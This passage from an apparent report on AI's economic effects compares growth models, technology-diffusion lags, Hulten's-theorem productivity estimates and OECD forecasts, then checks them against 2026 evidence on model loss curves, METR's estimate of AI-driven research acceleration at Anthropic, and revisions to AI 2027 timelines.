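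Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, repeat the exercise with newer technologies added.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Intensity of use relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
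| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The average lag is about two thirds shorter for a technology that is a century newer. Some of this fall comes from how Fink and colleagues date and measure technologies. They date 4G from its commercial launch but electric vehicles from a prototype. Their 4G data end in 2023, so they could not have observed a lag of more than 14 years. They also count everyone within reach of a 4G network, whether or not those people use it.

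Comin and Mestieri find that over two centuries, poorer countries caught up in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. The average country used technologies only 47% as intensively as Western countries. In their model, the trends in arrival and use together account for three quarters of the increase in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

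However, uneven diffusion between countries would not hold back world growth for long. Suppose countries that produce 60% of world output grow by 40% a year, while the rest grow by 3%. World growth is 25% in the first year. The fast countries then make up a growing share of world output, so world growth passes 30% in the third year even if the others don't speed up.

### An adoption curve in a growth model

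A growth model can include diffusion by separating what AI could do from how much of the economy uses it. Let P be output if everyone made full use of AI, relative to output without AI, and let a be the share of the economy that does so. If σ is 1 between the parts that use AI and the parts that don't, output is P^a. Its growth, measured continuously, has two sources:

growth = a × growth of P + yearly rise in a × ln P

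The first term is the gain to existing users as AI improves. The second is the gain to new users, who benefit from everything AI can do when they adopt it.

For the adoption share, economists often use an S-shaped logistic curve:

a = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t−m)))

Here t is time in years, m is the midpoint at which half the economy has adopted AI, and k is the speed of adoption. In the table below, 1% of the economy uses AI at the start and 99% does by year 2m. P, what AI could do, rises by 30% a year. In one case P stops rising once AI could make output ten times as large, which takes about nine years, and in the other it never stops. The figures show growth due to AI alone.

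| Year | P stops at tenfold, 5-year midpoint | P stops at tenfold, 20-year midpoint | P keeps rising, 5-year midpoint | P keeps rising, 20-year midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 1.5% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% | 34% | 7% |
| 15 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| 20 | 0% | 14% | 30% | 52% |
| 25 | 0% | 11% | 30% | 61% |
| 30 | 0% | 5% | 30% | 49% |

If the potential gain from AI is limited, slow adoption spreads growth over more years and lowers its peak. Output ends up ten times as large either way, but growth peaks at 60% if adoption reaches its midpoint after five years and at 14% if that takes 20 years. If AI keeps improving, slow adoption delays the acceleration, and growth first passes 30% in year 17 instead of year 5. It still peaks about as high, because late adopters have so much to catch up on.

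The size of a limited gain also matters. If the whole gain is available from the start, a threefold gain is enough to bring growth briefly to 30% with a five-year midpoint, but a 20-year midpoint requires a gain of nearly a hundredfold.

These results also depend on σ. If firms that use AI sell the same products as other firms and can take over their customers, growth in the last column passes 30% in year 11, when only 11% of firms have adopted AI. If σ is 0.5 and workers and machines cannot move, growth in that column never exceeds 26%, because output depends on the firms that have not yet adopted AI.

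A lag slows growth more inside a feedback loop, where each round of AI expansion can't start until firms have used and paid for the previous one. If each round doubles the amount of AI work, that work grows 15% a year with five-year rounds but only 3.5% a year with 20-year rounds, for as long as the loop runs. This applies mainly to the loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips.

In the employment model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cut hired hours by 4.6%. The same gain spread over seven years cut them by only a quarter of a percent, because existing products had time to expand and new ones had time to appear.

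The size of the lag to add depends on the model. Jones and Tonetti's automation rate of 1.7% a year already reflects slow diffusion in the past, so it needs no further lag. The default version of GATE and the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues include no lag.

The logistic curve is a simplification. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report that it doesn't fit measures of how intensively people use a technology. It better describes the share of people or firms that have started using one.

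### How many people use AI, and how much

According to Esposito and Zhang, the share of workers using AI at work rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, and firms' adoption trails their workers'. If use keeps rising at this pace, half of workers will be using AI by early 2027. That is just over four years after ChatGPT's release, which is close to the curve with a five-year midpoint.

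The recent pace looks more like the 20-year curve than the five-year one. Use rose from 33% to 45% in about two years. The same rise takes just over two years on the 20-year curve and about seven months on the five-year curve. If use continued along a logistic curve at this speed, it would reach 90% around 2035. But two data points are weak evidence, and use might level off well below 100%.

These figures count anyone who uses AI at work, including someone who drafts one email a week. With 45% of workers already using it, extending AI to everyone would multiply the number of users by at most 2.2. If AI now saves each user 5% of their working time, it saves about 2% of all working time, and universal use would raise that only to 5%. Larger gains have to come from people and firms doing much more of their work with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory found a gap between actual and feasible use, which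 suggests there is plenty of room for this.

### The case for a slow spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, as those of earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Each step has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not lead to a sudden change in the economy. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

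Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold this view while expecting AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Some barriers persist even where a technology works, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

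They don't treat these barriers as fixed. Regulators could, for example, accept more testing by computer simulation and redesign the approval process. The lag therefore depends partly on policy, so past lags are a less reliable guide to future ones.

Early evidence is consistent with AI spreading slowly, but also with it having little effect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that the effects of generative AI in labour force surveys and administrative data are modest compared with those in experiments. It suggests that firms have yet to make the organisational changes and other investments they need. Esposito and Zhang find that, up to early 2026, employment changed no differently in industries more exposed to AI than in others. Their model predicts this if adoption is gradual, but they point out that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on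 employment.

Jones also expects a slow transition, noting that electricity and computers changed the economy over about 50 years. But Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In the adoption example, these expectations correspond to a late midpoint and a large potential gain.

### The case for a faster spread

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes too large to compare with those from ordinary technologies. A narrower objection is that the causes of past delays may not apply to AI. A factory owner in 1910 had to build a new building to benefit fully from electric motors, but an office worker can use AI on an existing computer, and the provider can improve it overnight for every user at once.

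AI still requires some of the work that delayed earlier technologies, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the sceptics' reply that forecasters should look at how deeply AI is integrated into the economy rather than how many people sign up. A hospital that gives its doctors a chatbot is like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shaft. To redesign care around AI, the hospital also has to settle who is liable for mistakes, change its staffing and get regulators' approval.

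AI may be able to do part of this work. An AI agent can connect old databases, write training material and test a new process, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes a version of this argument to Davidson, who has a model of AI takeoff in which partial automation speeds up later adoption.

How much AI shortens the lag depends on what causes it. If half of a 20-year lag is technical work that AI can do almost instantly, and the other half is negotiation and approval, the midpoint of adoption falls to ten years. In the adoption example with P rising without limit, growth then passes 30% in year 9 instead of year 17. If P rises only tenfold, peak growth increases from 14% to 34%, so even a partial reduction in the lag can decide whether growth becomes explosive.

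New firms can avoid some of the delay because they have no old way of working to replace. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find 10–20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help with the tasks of founding a company. But new firms take time to replace old ones. In the computer era, firms that started in 1978 or later had 42% of US payroll jobs by 1998. Having 20% more new businesses each year would shorten that process only modestly.

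The argument for fast adoption is strongest inside AI companies. They build the technology, employ people who know how to use it, and don't need a regulator's approval to let it write their code. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. On a logistic curve, that is more than 30 times as fast as the spread of AI among workers in general. The two figures measure different things, and Anthropic's also reflects improvements in AI over those months. Even so, a lag of decades elsewhere in the economy would be weak evidence about how soon AI research will be automated.

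Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet take over such research, for reasons largely unrelated to adoption. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading AI agents. If agents become able to do this research, only a few companies would need to adopt them for a software intelligence explosion to occur. Most other firms could still be slow to use the results, and AI companies would need enough paying customers to fund more chips.

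## Simple models that predict little acceleration

Some of the simplest models predict some of the slowest growth, so simplicity alone does not make a model predict rapid growth. In the best known of these, the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplies four numbers together and estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade.

### Hulten's theorem

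Acemoglu's calculation rests on a result named after the economist Charles Hulten:

rise in productivity = affected tasks' share of output × saving in the cost of those tasks

Suppose an economy spends 10% of its resources on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. The same books now take 8% of resources, which frees 2% to produce something else, so output rises by about 2%. If markets work well and the saving is small, the gain depends only on bookkeeping's share of resources and how much cheaper it gets, not on σ or anything else about the economy. Firms may buy slightly more bookkeeping once it gets cheaper, but that adds little to the 2% gain.

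### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu circulated the calculation in 2024 and published it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula but changes three of the four numbers.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks in which using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
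| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the tasks' value | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

With Acemoglu's numbers, AI affects 4.6% of output and makes it 15% cheaper. The resulting gain of 0.7% equals about four months of normal growth in US income per person.

The largest difference is in the share of tasks AI could affect. Acemoglu's figure comes from researchers who judged which tasks a language model could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study based on the abilities each job requires, which gives a share three times as high.

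The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would be cost-effective for only 23% of vision tasks at current costs. Acemoglu keeps that share constant for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing gets 22% cheaper each year, which raises the share to about 50%. Acemoglu estimates the labour saving by averaging two experiments. He leaves out a third, on programming, because its task was very narrow, but Aghion and Bunel include it.

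Aghion and Bunel find the research they reviewed consistent with AI adding anywhere from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Acemoglu thinks even the low figure may be too high. In his first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he argues that the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, while some future gains must come from tasks that depend on context and have no objective measure of success.

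### Adding sectors

Economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, have added sectors to the calculation. They multiply a 30% gain per task by the share of a sector's tasks that AI can help with and by the share of firms that adopt AI. If 40% of firms adopt AI, a sector gains 9.6% over a decade when AI can help with 80% of its tasks, and 1.2% when AI can help with 10%.

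The OECD economists then combine the sectors in a model where firms buy from each other and prices adjust. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. The latest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and finds a gain of up to 0.9 points.

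Related OECD work measures other quantities. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. The OECD's December outlook estimates that wider and more intensive use of AI would add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

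The Baumol effect explains little of why these forecasts are low. The 2026 version finds that the effect stays small if σ between sectors is large enough or if workers and capital can move freely. To see why, suppose that the quarter of the US economy most exposed to AI becomes either 10% or ten times more productive, while the rest becomes 2% more productive.

| σ between sectors | Output gain if the exposed quarter improves by 10% | Output gain if it improves tenfold |
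|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 80% |
| 0.5, workers can move | 3.9% | 48% |
| 0.5, workers cannot move | 3.9% | 32% |
| 0.1, workers cannot move | 3.5% | 5% |

Even a very low σ hardly matters when productivity gains are as small as in the OECD's forecasts, but σ can determine almost the entire result when gains are large. Hulten's theorem ignores σ, so it would greatly overstate the effect of large gains if σ is well below 1. A simple model that predicts little acceleration with today's inputs could therefore predict too much with inputs that assume larger gains.

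The table also shows that the Baumol effect is worse when workers can't leave the improving sector, although the effect is usually associated with workers moving to slower sectors. In the *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief explain that if workers stay, the sector produces more than people want and its prices fall further. Workers who leave can instead produce something that has become relatively scarce.

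How quickly firms adopt AI matters more. In *AI Meets Trade*, the average gain rises by about 50% if firms adopt AI as fast as mobile phones were adopted, and falls by about 40% if they adopt it as slowly as electricity.

### What the calculations hold fixed

The formula cannot produce explosive growth over a decade, whatever the inputs. If AI could do every task profitably and labour costs fell to zero, productivity would rise by labour's share, 57%, or 4.6% a year. Strictly, a 57% fall in costs would let output rise 2.3-fold, but that is still only 8.8% a year. The formula counts a single round of savings and does not let those savings produce more AI or better ideas.

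Acemoglu's calculation also keeps AI's ability and cost fixed at their initial levels. Letting AI improve raises the forecast, and researchers have measured part of this effect. If computing costs halved every year, using AI would pay in about 80% of the affected tasks after ten years, raising Acemoglu's estimate from 0.07 to about 0.24 points. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues allow for software built on 2023 language models. This raises the share of tasks that AI can help with in finance, software and similar services from about 50% to about 80%.

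But the OECD economists based their gain per task on seven experiments run between 2020 and 2023, none of which tested the agents that now do whole software projects. Newer tools probably save more time, though Demirer and colleagues' data on programming suggest that much of the extra code never becomes finished software. Workers may also waste the time they save. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, multiplies hours of AI use by the efficiency gain and gets 0.25 to 0.5 points of productivity growth over a year. It calls this "almost certainly too generous", partly because the calculation assumes that people put all the saved time to productive use.

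Aghion and Bunel also hold research productivity fixed. If AI helped people find new ideas, growth would rise for as long as research kept improving, whereas the gain from automating production ends once everyone has adopted AI. They expect the effect on research to be positive but call it "difficult to quantify" and leave it out. It could be as large as all the effects they include combined. In the earlier example of gradually automated research, technology growth rises by about 0.6 percentage points, though that figure comes from a model rather than a measurement of AI's effect on research.

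New products and tasks are harder still to include, because Hulten's theorem weights each improvement by current spending. In 1990 it would have given web search a weight of zero. A standard formula from trade economics shows how much this omission might matter. If new products take 10% of spending after ten years and the elasticity of substitution between competing products (σ) is 4, people gain about as much as if all the old products had become 3.6% cheaper to make. If σ is 8, the gain is 1.5%. Both figures are sizeable next to Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%, though GDP statistics may miss much of the benefit.

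Neither Aghion and Bunel nor the OECD economists estimate how many new products AI will create. Early evidence from app stores is discouraging, since the number of new apps rose sharply but their total use did not increase. New tasks can also slow later growth in models where machines eventually take over all work. If AI creates essential jobs that only people can do, output rises at first, but human work remains a bottleneck for longer.

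The last omission is the stock of AI capital, meaning the chips, software and data that firms accumulate. Ordinary investment explains why the OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth became 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. The economist Jonathan Haskel has presented an estimate that also counts investment in software, data and other intangible assets. According to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, it puts AI's contribution to labour productivity growth at up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

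The computer boom suggests that Hulten's theorem can miss much of a technology's effect on growth. According to slides also called *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025), productivity in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. With the initial share, Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 0.4 percentage points a year. Yet *AI Meets Trade* cites estimates that information technology added 1 to 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. The rest came from sources including software and firms' purchases of far more computers.

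Haskel's estimate extrapolates from recent investment, so it does not cover an economy in which AI workers replace people and their output funds more AI workers. The OECD's estimates do not cover it either, because they leave out the production of AI altogether. That feedback loop and the one through research make growth explosive in the faster models. A low result from Hulten's theorem is therefore evidence about the direct savings from AI, but not about how strong those loops will be.

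### Extending the trend

The simplest growth model assumes that income per person will keep growing at about 2% a year. It has a good record in the United States, where growth stayed close to that rate through electrification and the spread of computers. Rapid growth would be unusual by comparison. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, quotes the economist Matt Clancy's calculation that ten years of growth at 20% would produce as much progress as about 90 years at 2%.

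However, the 2% trend already includes the effects of adopting major new technologies. In Jones and Tonetti's central estimate, most US TFP growth since 1950 depended on machines taking over new tasks. AI may just be the next technology needed to keep growth at 2%. This is why Filippucci and colleagues warn in *AI Meets Trade* against adding their estimates to existing growth forecasts, which usually assume some continued technological progress. Adding Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points to the 2% trend gives 2.7%, but growth could still be 2% if older technologies are contributing less.

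The trend could also be too high. Labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023, according to an OECD report quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). If technological progress depends on population growth, as in Jones's equation, then without AI a shrinking population would eventually push growth below the trend.

Extending a trend cannot predict an acceleration before it shows up in the data. The forecast also depends on the period chosen. Growth looks steady over the past 150 years, but not over the thousands of years that Davidson considers.

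Aghion and Bunel instead extrapolate from earlier technologies, on the assumption that AI has the same effect as one of them. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year during the wave of electrification in the 1920s, and in the United States from 1.4% to 2.2% during the computer boom. AI would then add 1.3 or 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. These estimates are higher than Acemoglu's, but neither technology could replace people in most kinds of work, so the comparison assumes that AI won't either.

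### Choosing which omissions to correct

All these models leave something out, so the forecast depends on which omissions economists choose to correct and when they stop. Potlogea and Ho raise this problem with GATE, which predicted growth of 23% in 2027. They added frictions that slowed the predicted growth, but kept them optional because continuing to add them would raise "a question of whether we're forcing the model" to give a desired result.

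Suppose each friction lowers predicted growth by a third. Starting from 23%, an economist who finds anything below 12% believable will stop after two frictions, at 10%. An economist who insists on less than 5% will stop after four. Both may have chosen realistic frictions, but their expectations determined when they stopped adding them, and therefore what they forecast. The bias grows if economists search for missing frictions when a forecast looks too fast, but not for missing feedback loops when it looks too slow.

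The practice has some justification, because a strange result is often a sign of a mistake. Xinhua reports that the OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.3% in 2027, so a model that gives 23% is almost certainly wrong. Slow adoption and the lack of capable robots are also real, whatever result an economist hoped for.

But a model can match growth in 2027 and still have the wrong friction. In the earlier adoption example with a 20-year midpoint, AI adds the same amount to growth in year 5 whether its potential stops at a tenfold gain or keeps rising. By year 20, it adds almost four times as much if its potential keeps rising. An economist could correct the near-term forecast with either assumption and reach very different conclusions about the long run.

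The opposite worry is that models leave out whatever is hard to put into an equation. Rinehart points to data centres waiting for permits, businesses changing how they produce things, and consumers adapting, and concludes that explosive growth would require AI to spread without friction. Economists try to choose simplifications that make little difference under familiar conditions, but these may matter a great deal when growth is ten times as fast.

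That conclusion is too strong, because slow adoption can delay explosive growth without preventing it, as in the adoption example. Other effects besides frictions are also hard to model. Aghion and Bunel left out AI's effect on new ideas because they could not quantify it, and new products are missing for much the same reason. Both omissions make the predicted growth too slow.

Economists can limit this bias by using separate evidence to set the strength of each friction before they see the forecast. The OECD economists do this for adoption, using the spread of electricity, computers and mobile phones. Potlogea and Ho instead chose some deliberately severe settings, such as a complete ban on workers moving between tasks, but published the results with and without the frictions so readers could compare them.

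Smaller choices can add up in the same way. Filippucci and colleagues assume a 30% gain per task, which they call relatively conservative. The studies they reviewed report an average of 37%, or 31% without programming. Some of those studies measured time saved, and a worker who finishes a task in 40% less time can complete 67% more tasks. Converting all the results to gains in output raises the average without programming to 41%. If the total gain rose in proportion, the OECD's upper estimate for the United States would be about 1.2 points a year instead of 0.9. A cautious value makes sense for any one input, but the forecast will be too low if most of the inputs are.

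## How the forecasts compare with events so far

By late 2026, there was much stronger evidence that AI research had sped up than that AI had caused the speedup. Economic growth had not risen noticeably, which is strong evidence against a few forecasts but very weak evidence against most.

### OpenAI's loss record

The best public data on the pace of AI research are measurements of loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this value over many words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every correct word a probability of 100%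 would have a loss of zero.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-4o, from 2024, has a loss of 0.904, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, which means a probability of about 47%.

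Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold figure by fitting two connected straight lines to these data, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026, where the lines meet, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the earlier pace, the improvement from o3, released in 2025, to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years. Each further drop in loss usually takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last, so the straight lines may understate the change. But the steeper line covers only nine months.

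OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

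By a rough calculation, a backlog could make steady research look several times faster. Suppose research moved at a constant pace, but two years' worth of it did not make it into a finished model in the three and a quarter years before February 2026. Loss would have fallen at 38% of its normal pace. If all the delayed work then arrived within nine months, along with nine months of new work, loss would have fallen at 3.7 times its normal pace, more than nine times as fast as in the earlier period. That case is extreme, because GPT-4.5 did lower OpenAI's loss during the slow years. A one-year backlog would give a ratio of 3.4, about half the ratio Cotra and Denain measured.

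If this explanation is right, the fall in loss will slow as the backlog runs out. It had not clearly slowed by November, when an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732. According to Lorica, Pachocki instead thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly from AI's own work. Data from 2027 should help distinguish the two explanations.

The measurement could also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI concedes the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. This may affect the comparison, but because of its timing, it would distort the slow years more than the recent fall.

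Testing on code is a larger problem. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from choosing how much code to include in the training data, and extra code could lower the loss on code without improving other abilities as much. Raschka would also like to see loss plotted against the computing power used for training. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

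### Lower loss and greater capability

In December, Kaplan responded by publishing the same kind of record for Anthropic's models. The table gives both companies' figures as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
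| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The companies measured loss on different text, so the loss figures can be compared only within each company. Anthropic also tested Claude at its best internal settings but OpenAI's models at their public settings, which may favour Claude.

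Loss is a poor guide to gains in a model's capability because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Loss fell 70 times as much from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra as it had from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 27 points, only slightly more than the 22 before. METR, where Cotra and Denain work, likewise found no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index, according to 机器之心. So loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast.

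The decline in Anthropic's loss has accelerated much less than the decline in OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or by about 0.020 a year. It then fell roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, to 0.225 in November. But that last figure comes from an unreleased model. The best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, which is almost exactly what the earlier pace would have produced by November. Dating released models by their launch and internal models by their completion makes the recent pace look faster than it was.

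The difference between the companies fits the idea that OpenAI was partly catching up. It also makes a sevenfold acceleration the wrong figure to use in a model of the whole AI industry.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential company information to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, with a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.4.

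Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, would account for a similar acceleration without any help from AI researchers. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, on top of the doubling from reinforcement learning, nostalgebraist argues, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they did originally.

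Loss data could help test this explanation, because Anthropic measures loss before reinforcement learning begins. If loss has been falling twice as fast since April, something other than reinforcement learning must also have improved. But the acceleration in capabilities began in late 2025, before the apparent change in loss, so both explanations could be partly right.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some support for the role of reinforcement learning. It finds that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. One index, based on the WeirdML test, shows no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

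In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether an earlier burst of progress at Anthropic happened because AI had made the company's researchers productive enough to advance three times as fast. Todd found other explanations more plausible but did not rule this one out.

Even if AI does make research 1.7 times as fast, progress may not keep accelerating. Research that stays 1.7 times as fast reaches every later milestone sooner but never speeds up further. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement adds enough speed to produce the next one faster, and Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the gain per capability point is too small for that. A single estimate of the current speed can't show whether improvements add enough speed, but repeating METR's assessment every few months could.

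### Progress without larger training runs

Kaplan's account is relevant to the role of computing power in the growth models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

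Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic had more and more chips for these purposes while its algorithms improved, so the improvement does not show what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing. This makes it weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion than it may seem.

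Smaller training runs weaken one argument about bottlenecks. In their pessimistic estimates, Whitfill and Wu assume that useful experiments must be as large as the biggest models, which had been growing quickly. If the size of frontier training runs levels off, a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many frontier-sized experiments. Researchers would then be less short of computing power than in the years Whitfill and Wu studied.

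The effects of better algorithms and more computing power are also hard to separate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that the main benefit of better model designs may have been to let developers use more computing power. Training runs of that size would once have broken down, so comparing small models misses much of the gain from better designs.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

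*AI 2027* made specific predictions, so it is easier to check than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they could measure advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, something the scenario expected after a year would take about 18 months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The result depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the predictions. Averaging within categories first gives 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the overall figure from 65% to about 75%. At the original 65%, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of within 2027. Before accounting for any help from AI, they expected slower growth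 in computing power and staff to delay the transition further.

Their forecasts for the future have moved earlier throughout 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
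| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think it likely to arrive in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The change between April and November is therefore larger than it looks from the dates alone.

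New data caused only part of the revision in April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. This was a judgement about how hard the milestone is. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

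By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the time horizon as a weak basis for the forecast, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder. It favoured extrapolating the speed-up that AI gives engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. Doubling that gain repeatedly makes them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. The forecast is the date when the speed-up reaches the level expected of an automated coder. The method needs an accurate figure for today's speed-up, which companies mostly estimate by asking their staff.

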